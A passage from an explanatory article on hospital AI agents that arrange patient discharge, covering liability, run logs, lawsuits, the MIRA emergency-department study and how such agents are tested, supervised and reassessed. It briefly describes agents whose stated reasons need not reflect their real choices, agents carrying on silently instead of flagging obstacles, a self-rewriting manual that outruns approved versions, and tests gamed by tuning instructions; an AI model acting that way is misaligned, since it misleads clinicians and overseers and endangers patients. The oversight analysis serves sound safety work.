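| Who booked the visit? | The account, perhaps the doctor's | The agent, and the person it acted for |
| Why was there no blood test? | Nothing, because there was no order | The call that returned "labs at visit" and the agent's next step |
| Which software was running? | Perhaps the application's name | The model version, instructions and tools |
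| What did the doctor approve? | That the doctor opened and signed the plan, and when | The exact text on the screen |

FHIR already has a type of entry, called Provenance, that can record which software acted and the person on whose behalf it acted. A hospital still has to require its vendors to fill it in.

An agent's stated reasons are weaker evidence than its tool calls, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect what determined its choice. The log can prove that the agent read the template before it moved on, but not that the template caused the omission. Rerunning the case may not establish the cause either, especially if the developer has retired the model.

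Logs can also be deleted before a patient sues. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but patients have three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive and commonly two or three years in the United States. A hospital should keep the run log for at least as long as a patient can bring a claim.

Doctors have reason to be wary of more detailed logs, because a record that a doctor spent 11 seconds reviewing an agent's plan would be strong evidence of carelessness. To be fair to the doctor, the same log should show how many other plans were waiting.

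### Court cases and settlements

Several disputes involve related software, although none of them decides who pays when an agent with write access harms a patient.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarized patients' charts at several large Texas hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general said this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy and risks. The case shows that a vendor can face consequences for its accuracy claims even if no patient proves an injury.

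In a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, families allege that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had told its members that clinicians would make these decisions, so the case depends partly on whether clinicians actually made them.

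A proposed class action filed in November 2025 accuses Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego, of recording visits with an AI scribe without patients' consent. The complaint also alleges that notes falsely stated that patients had consented. If that is true, clinicians signed notes recording consent that patients never gave.

### Blame without control

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that responsibility for AI in healthcare is spread over so many parties that it effectively belongs to no one. Developers call their systems tools, hospitals point to the vendor's marketing, and clinicians remain liable. They add that disagreement over the word "agentic" makes it easier for each group to place responsibility elsewhere. They also cite earlier work that found no party fully meets the traditional conditions of moral accountability, roughly that a person controls an outcome and understands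 it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the clinician's position a "moral crumple zone," who absorbs the blame for a system that others designed.

The argument against blaming the doctor is strongest when the doctor has little control, such as when they must approve 30 plans before noon and can't change the agent or see its log. Blaming the doctor also gives the hospital less reason to fix the template that led to the missed blood test, so other patients may miss theirs.

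But the doctor in this example had some control. Checking a patient's potassium after a dose change is routine, and the doctor could have looked for the order. Under American law, liability can also extend beyond the doctor, and a malpractice insurer or the hospital usually pays. We can't tell from the interviews how courts divide the blame, because the researchers did not study judgments.

Strictly, an accountability gap exists when no one both had control over what caused a harm and can be held to answer for it. The missing blood test doesn't qualify, because the hospital had control and the patient can sue it. The more likely injustice is that the doctor gets the larger share of the blame because the doctor's signature is the easiest thing to prove. A true gap could arise if the error came from an unannounced model update that neither the hospital nor the builder could have detected, and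 the model's developer could not be held to answer.

### Proposed remedies

Under enterprise liability, the hospital would be liable for any harm caused by negligence in its care, and the patient wouldn't have to show which person or program was at fault. This suits mistakes that involve an agent and several parties, and it puts the cost on the organization that can change the workflow. The main objection is that the hospital would pay for defects in a model it can't inspect. Large hospital systems could recover some of the money through their contracts, but small ones might have to give up useful agents. Enterprise liability would still best fit the case of the missing blood test, because the hospital controlled most of what went wrong.

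Insurance could pay patients faster, especially through a no-fault fund that compensates them without a lawsuit, but premiums would be hard to set. With the earlier figures, a hospital with 50,000 discharges a year would expect two serious injuries from missing tests, and anything from zero to five would be unsurprising. An insurer would need data from many hospitals to tell whether a low injury count reflected a safe agent or chance, and a model update could make that data obsolete. If every hospital paid the same premium, careful hospitals would subsidize the rest.

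Some legal scholars propose making liability depend on how autonomous the software is, so that companies bear more of it as clinicians do less. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues object that people disagree about where assistance ends and autonomy begins. The rule would work better if courts applied it to each action rather than to the whole product. For example, if an agent booked a visit alone but a doctor signed the plan, a good log would record who did each.

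Mandatory logs would help under any of these systems. Without a log, the patient might never learn that the agent had read "labs at visit," and the doctor would have no way to prove it. The main objection is that logs create a detailed record of patients and staff, which hackers could steal and managers could use to monitor employees. Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets. Lawmakers could address many of these concerns by allowing access to the logs only for safety investigations and legal claims.

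## How are these agents assessed before they are allowed to act?

A careful hospital would test an agent in a simulation, then on the hospital's past cases, then on current patients without letting it act. The hospital would then run a small supervised pilot before letting the agent work alone, one kind of action at a time. Neither the United States nor England appears to require all of these stages, and most published evidence comes from simulations and past cases.

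The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group of health systems and technology companies, released a guide to AI agents in July 2026. CHAI (2026) acknowledges there is no accepted gold standard for evaluating agents, so each hospital has to choose its own tests and decide what counts as passing.

### Sandbox tests and how to grade them

In a sandbox, an agent can order, cancel and book without affecting a patient. Testers can also create rare problems. For the invented heart-failure patient, the simulated oxygen supplier could refuse the order, send an ambiguous reply or never answer, and testers could run each version 50 times. These tests can show that an agent is dangerous before it is used on patients, but they can't establish that it is safe, because the simulation contains only the difficulties its designers thought of.

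Testers grade the runs in three main ways, often in combination:

- **Record state:** Ordinary code inspects the record after the run. It might look for one oxygen order, a blood test dated a week after the dose change, and no changes that nobody requested. This gives the same result every time, but it can't judge whether a note makes sense, and it may fail an agent that found a different acceptable solution.
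- **Rubric:** Experts write criteria in advance, such as "the plan names who will check the potassium result." Graders then agree more often, but they may overlook any problem that the rubric leaves out.
- **Model judge:** A language model reads the agent's work and decides whether it meets the criteria. It can grade thousands of runs overnight, but it may favor writing like its own or share the agent's misunderstandings.

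PhysicianBench grades agents with both code and a model judge. The choice of judge can affect scores a lot. In χ-Bench, using a different judge lowered the leading agent's score by about six percentage points.

To validate a judge, physicians grade a sample of the same work without seeing its verdicts. But high agreement can be misleading. If 95 of 100 plans are acceptable, a judge that approves all 100 agrees with the physicians 95% of the time and misses every bad plan. A hospital should therefore measure the share of physician-rejected plans that the judge also rejects, using a sample with enough bad plans to do so.

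### MIRA, an agent in a simulated emergency department

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, Nature, June 2026) is the strongest sandbox study so far. Its agent, MIRA, ran on GPT-4o and used o1-preview to plan, both old models when the study was published.

The team tested it on 574 past emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, the database of real hospital records that Planner–Auditor also used. Each patient had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. A case went as follows:

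1. MIRA learned the patient's main complaint and questioned a simulated patient, a language model that knew only the history in the real chart.
2. It requested examination findings, laboratory tests and scans. The sandbox returned the real results from the first 24 hours, or "N/A" if nobody had done the test.
3. It prescribed medicines and searched a catalog of more than 80,000 procedures for any that the patient needed.
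4. It admitted the patient with a diagnosis, which ended the case. If it hadn't finished after 20 turns of conversation, the software made it do so.

MIRA had 11 tools and sent its orders through a FHIR server. For laboratory tests, the software allowed only codes from a fixed list, so the model could not order a test that didn't exist.

MIRA's diagnosis matched the chart in 88.9% of cases. It missed two of 148 cases of appendicitis but did worse on pneumonia, where it matched the chart in 72.4% of cases. Physicians then worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient and a graphical version of the same tools. MIRA was right in 87.8% of those, four board-certified physicians in 78.1%, and six physicians of mixed experience in 71.1%.

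Only one physician from each group saw each case, so the board-certified result depends on four people who handled about 78 cases each. One weak performer could account for a good part of the gap.

The interface may also have put the physicians at a disadvantage. MIRA requested about 51% of the blood tests in the charts, compared with 28% for the board-certified physicians. Ferber and colleagues had deliberately left out the standard panels that bundle common blood tests, which a doctor in a real emergency department can usually order with a click. The physicians had to tick a box for each test, while a language model can list 20 tests as easily as two.

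MIRA requested slightly fewer scans than the physicians. It requested 53.5% of the procedures recorded in the charts, compared with 38.3% for the board-certified group. It also followed treatment guidelines more often.

A physician reviewed 468 of MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients to assess their safety. The physician found no severe drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys, but 11 prescriptions had the wrong dose and 15 had the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of by vein. The physician could rate a prescription "likely safe" just because the record contained nothing against it.

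Ferber and colleagues also changed the simulated patients, for example by making them anxious or having them speak only French. They concluded that MIRA's accuracy was stable, but the results don't fully support this. When they changed the patient's sex, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 2.5 to 17.5). The drop was not statistically significant after correction for testing six changes, but 80 cases per change are too few to rule out a real effect.

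### What the peer reviewers objected to

Nature also published the reviewers' reports and the team's replies under the paper's title, *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The system's name in these documents is AIDOC, which the team dropped because a company that sells radiology AI already uses it.

One reviewer objected that GPT-4o was grading MIRA, an agent built on GPT-4o. The team therefore had a board-certified physician check samples of the grading without knowing whether the work came from MIRA or a person. The physician agreed with GPT-4o on 96.5% of 200 diagnoses and 94.5% of 256 judgments about guidelines. If all the grading errors on diagnoses had favored MIRA, by passing its wrong answers and failing the physicians' right ones, they could explain about seven points of its ten-point lead. The team found no sign of such a bias, but only 37 patients had diagnoses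 from both MIRA and physicians, and the team acknowledges that this check could have missed a bias.

The same reviewer found a more serious problem in how the first version scored patients' home medicines. AIDOC matched 94.6% of them and the physicians 5.1%. The physicians had often written "continue home meds," which is normal in an emergency department, but the scoring counted that as no match. The final paper gives credit for the phrase. Under this scoring, the newly added board-certified physicians differed from the chart in only 11.5% of decisions. When an agent appears to beat a hospital's staff by a huge margin, the hospital should read what the staff wrote before trusting the result.

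Reviewers also complained that an agent could raise its score for procedures by ordering too many. The team added a measure it was already using for tests, the Tversky distance:

D = 1 − c / (c + 2x + m)

Here c is the number of items in both the agent's orders and the chart, x is the number only the agent ordered, and m is the number it missed. Extra items count double, and a perfect match scores 0. If the chart lists ten tests and the agent orders eight of them plus two others, D = 1 − 8/(8 + 4 + 2) ≈ 0.43. For procedures, MIRA scored 0.415 and the board-certified physicians 0.556, so MIRA's orders were closer to the charts. A closer match is not quite the same as better care because, as Kather and colleagues write in the paper's supplement, a chart records one of many valid routes to a diagnosis, and some of its tests may have been routine rather than useful.

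The original comparison group had only six physicians: four residents (one newly licensed), a radiologist, and a specialist in blood cancers. Reviewers wanted emergency physicians, but Germany, where the study took place, has no separate specialty for them, so the team recruited four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of practice. MIRA led the first group by about 17 points and the second by 10.

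The objections about realism were harder to answer. The simulated patient's history came from a discharge summary, which a doctor writes after the diagnosis is known, so a reviewer suspected that the patient described its symptoms too clearly. The team asked it the same questions in different words and got consistent answers 99.4% of the time. The team also found no case among 933 in which the patient revealed the diagnosis. These checks show that the simulated patient follows its script, but not that it behaves like a real patient, who may forget half her medicines.

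The original cases also included only patients who had been admitted, so they couldn't be used to test whether the agent would send home someone who needed a bed. The team wrote 80 new cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). A modified version of MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission, along with nine of the 42 who could have gone home.

The team declined two other suggestions. One was to have a clinician act as the hospital's systems, with delays and shortages, which the team considered a separate study. The other was to ask the physicians how realistic the simulation was. The team replied that the physicians' memories would be unreliable by then and that they had implicitly validated the simulation by completing the cases. The second argument is weak, because people can complete an unrealistic test.

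The final paper also warns, at a reviewer's request, that GPT-4o may have been trained on MIMIC-IV, which would make the scores too high. One reviewer thought 56 patients were too few for the safety check and later credited the team with extending it to the full cohort, but the published paper still reports the prescribing checks for 56 patients.

In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol accepts that MIRA improved diagnostic accuracy but objects that its cases were clean and complete, while real medicine involves missing and conflicting information. The MIRA study is good evidence that an agent can take a case from history to orders in a sandbox, but it did not test discharge planning or simulate problems outside the hospital. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* adapted MIRA's framework for models that a hospital can run itself, but left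 out the connection to an EHR, so it tests diagnosis rather than the ability to act.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent handles n cases and causes no serious harm. If its true rate of serious harm is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with that record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05, np must be about 3, which gives the rule of three:

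p ≈ 3/n

With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

| Cases with no event | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 38 (patients MIRA had to admit) | 8% |
| 56 (patients in MIRA's prescribing check) | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 933 (MIRA study cases checked for leaked diagnoses) | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Despite its perfect record on admissions, MIRA could still wrongly send home one in 13 patients who need a bed. Even 3,000 cases without serious harm might not be enough evidence for a hospital with 50,000 discharges a year, because the true rate of serious harm could still be 0.1%, or 50 cases a year.

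The rule assumes that the cases are independent, future patients will resemble those tested, and reviewers would notice every harm. If reviewers notice only half, the limit doubles to about 6/n. If they notice every harm and find one, the limit is about 4.7/n.

### Replaying the hospital's own cases

MIRA was also tested by replaying past cases, but these came from one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. A hospital learns more about its own risks by replaying last month's discharges. Those cases can't have been in the model's training data, and they include local details that can mislead an agent, such as the booking template that listed "labs at visit" when nobody had ordered any.

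Testers have to hide everything staff wrote after the agent starts work. Otherwise, a plan made on Friday could draw on a note from the following Monday. They also need clinicians to judge any disagreement between the agent and the chart, since either could be wrong.

A replay can show whether the agent would have noticed that the heart-failure patient needed a blood test, but not what would have happened after a different decision. If the agent chooses a supplier that the hospital never called, nobody knows whether that supplier had oxygen. The patient's recovery doesn't show whether the agent's choice would have worked either, because it resulted from the care she actually received.

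### Silent mode

In silent mode, the agent works on current patients' cases while the software records its proposals and blocks its actions. Testers can see how it handles late results, interrupted connections and notes that change during the day, and how long it takes when 30 patients are due for discharge.

Silent mode, in which the software runs but its outputs aren't acted on, works better for testing a program that predicts risk than for testing an agent. A risk score is complete once it is calculated, but an agent's second step depends on the response to its first, and in silent mode there is no response. If the agent requests oxygen at 10 a.m., the supplier never receives the request. When a case manager orders the oxygen at noon, the agent may mistake that order for its own. Testers can compare the agent's first proposed action with what staff did, or restart the agent from the real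 record after each step, but they can't watch it carry out a whole plan.

Before a silent trial, in which the agent runs without acting, the hospital has to decide what to do if the agent flags something staff have missed. If it flags a missing potassium test, for example, a clinician should check, even though intervening affects the trial's results. Someone therefore has to read serious warnings the same day.

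### A supervised pilot

A pilot is the first stage in which the agent affects care. The agent proposes actions, clinicians approve or correct them, and the approved ones take effect. The hospital can now see how suppliers and patients respond, how much time staff save, and which proposals they reject.

The hospital should store each proposal as the agent first made it. If it keeps only the corrected version, the agent will seem more accurate than it is. The hospital should also track readmissions and delays on a similar ward without the agent, because these may change for other reasons.

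A successful pilot doesn't show what the agent would do unsupervised. Clinicians may have caught its worst mistakes, or approved them without looking closely. Pilots also tend to be small. A ward that discharges five patients a day discharges about 150 in a month, and even if none of them is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be 2%.

### Staged autonomy

After the pilot, the hospital can drop the staff approval requirement for some actions and keep it for others. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, an online guide, matches oversight to what the agent does. Under its scheme, staff periodically review software that sorts messages, respond to alerts from an agent that submits insurance requests, and approve each change an agent makes to a medication list.

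A Utah pilot loosens oversight in stages, though it is for outpatients. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review, the state began the pilot on October 5, 2026, and it lets AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of drugs applied to the skin.

| Patients | Physician's role | Highest compatible rate if no serious harm has occurred by the end |
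|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription first | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

The calculations in the last column are not part of the pilot's rules. They also make the AI look slightly better than it is, because a physician may have stopped some harmful prescriptions among the first 100.

The design makes sense for acne creams, since a poor choice usually means irritated skin and another prescription. Mistakes in hospital discharge can be much more serious, and reviewing a decision afterwards doesn't help a patient who has already gone home without oxygen. A hospital using this design should count correct decisions separately for each kind of action, because booking 100 check-ups correctly is no evidence that an agent can arrange oxygen reliably. It should also set an error limit and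 return the agent to full supervision if it reaches that limit.

Counting this way takes time. If 30 patients leave each day and one in ten needs oxygen, the agent would handle 100 oxygen orders in about five weeks, 500 in five and a half months, and 3,000 in almost three years.

### Standards and review processes

In England, two national standards cover the clinical safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organization that uses the product. Both require a risk assessment, and the manufacturer must also keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer.

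Each party lists hazards, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and records what it will do about them. For a discharge agent, one hazard would be marking a patient ready to leave without home oxygen. An old note could cause this, and a rule that blocks discharge until the supplier confirms could control it. This method suits agents fairly well because the assessment can start from the harm rather than from a list of the software's steps, although an agent can still cause the harm in a way that nobody listed.

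The current versions, DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, date from 2018. *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, from NHS England, says the standards don't adequately address the risks of AI and other newer technologies. NHS England's explanation of the review mentions machine learning and software that listens to visits, but not agents. Focus groups in 2025 wanted to keep the standards mandatory and said the means of enforcing them were insufficient.

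The standards' legal force is less clear than the word "mandatory" suggests. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required, while the review says that health bodies must "have regard to" the standards. Amendments that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 created a stronger duty to comply and allowed it to cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions of the standards.

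The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, published guidance with CHAI in 2025. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample representative of the place where it will be used. Hospitals should then monitor the tool locally and report safety events confidentially. The guidance doesn't mention agents. It says hospitals can check administrative tools periodically but should check tools that drive clinical decisions more often. This advice suits agents badly, because a mistake in administrative work such as arranging oxygen can put the patient back in the hospital.

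The Joint Commission began certifying hospitals' use of AI in June 2026. The program is voluntary and does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certificate may show that a hospital has a sound process for governing AI, but not that its discharge agent works. In May, CHAI (2026) published playbooks to help hospitals set up such governance.

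CHAI's July guide, which addresses agents directly, advises developers to ask clinicians how they would supervise an employee doing the same task. It also advises asking them what the agent could get wrong that a person almost certainly wouldn't, such as carrying on silently when it should ask for help. The guide recommends that an identified person approve an agent's output before it enters the EHR. Taken literally, this recommendation would rule out agents that book appointments on their own, which hospitals already use.

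CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, which accompanies the guide, suggests a set of measurements. It warns that its benchmark values are reference points rather than pass marks, and advises hospitals to set thresholds from a local baseline. That is reasonable, but a hospital under pressure to adopt an agent could set a threshold that the agent already meets, so hospitals should set their thresholds before they see the results.

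The measurements are also incomplete. CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework* sorts them by type of action and type of risk. A PDF version from CHAI marks 32 gaps and lists no measurements specific to how agents interact with data or hand work over. Both matter a great deal for discharge, where a case passes between many people.

*A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya et al., 2022) describes the review process at Duke Health in North Carolina. A model moves from development to silent evaluation, then to a limited trial of its effectiveness, and finally to general use, with a review before each move. The hospital can stop a model at any review, which is the main strength of the design. But Duke wrote the process for models that predict risk, so a version for agents would also have to cover permissions, tool calls and unfinished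 tasks.

A review process protects patients only if agents go through it. One health system in CHAI's working group found that the number of agents built with its approved low-code tools was about three times the number of uses that had passed formal review. Epic's Agent Factory could make this gap more common. A hospital can prevent it by configuring its software to block write access for any agent without an approval on file.

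### When an assessment no longer applies

An assessment covers a particular model, with specific instructions and tools, in one hospital. Changing any of these can change what the agent does, even if the product's name stays the same.

A new model may be better on average but worse at something the hospital relies on. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, for example, were worse at mentioning obstacles in two tests. MIRA's results apply to GPT-4o, and a newer model would probably diagnose more accurately, but someone would have to repeat the prescribing checks to know whether it still avoids dangerous drug interactions.

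An agent's instructions can matter as much as its model. Asclepius, the simulated emergency doctor, has a second agent that rewrites its manual between shifts, so the version that testers approved may no longer be in use the next day. A hospital could let the second agent propose changes but adopt them only after the new manual passes the same tests.

Moving an agent to another hospital can invalidate its test results. "Labs at visit" may mean at one clinic that the tests have been ordered and at another that someone still needs to order them. The second hospital may also use different order screens, or a supplier that closes at noon on Fridays. The second hospital can use the first's sandbox results as a starting point, but it needs to run its own replay and pilot.

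The practical solution is to keep a fixed set of local cases and run them again after every change. Total scores are not enough for this. Suppose the old version passes 270 of 300 cases and the new one passes 276:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 258 | 12 |
| **Old version fails** | 18 | 12 |

The new version fixed 18 of the old version's failures and introduced 12 new ones. McNemar's test, which Ferber and colleagues used to compare MIRA with physicians, uses only these 30 cases. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Clinicians should read all 12 new failures. If any of these failures would send a patient home without the oxygen they need, the hospital should keep the old version until someone fixes the problem. Since agents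 vary between runs, testers should also repeat each case several times.

If developers keep adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes these cases, the test becomes less useful. The hospital should therefore keep some cases hidden from them and regularly add new ones, including real failures.

The amount of retesting can depend on the change. The fixed cases may be enough for a minor correction to the instructions. A new model should also go through a short period of silent mode and supervision. If the agent gains permission to do something new, such as cancelling orders, the hospital should assess that action from the beginning.

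Official guidance supports reassessment but leaves the details to hospitals. In a 2024 letter quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*, British health minister Gillian Merron wrote that the English standards apply throughout a record system's life, including version upgrades. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to have vendors tell them about model updates, which may require an unplanned check. If a vendor can change the model without notice, the hospital may not know that its assessment is out of date. The hospital's contract should let it keep the old version running until the new one has passed assessment.
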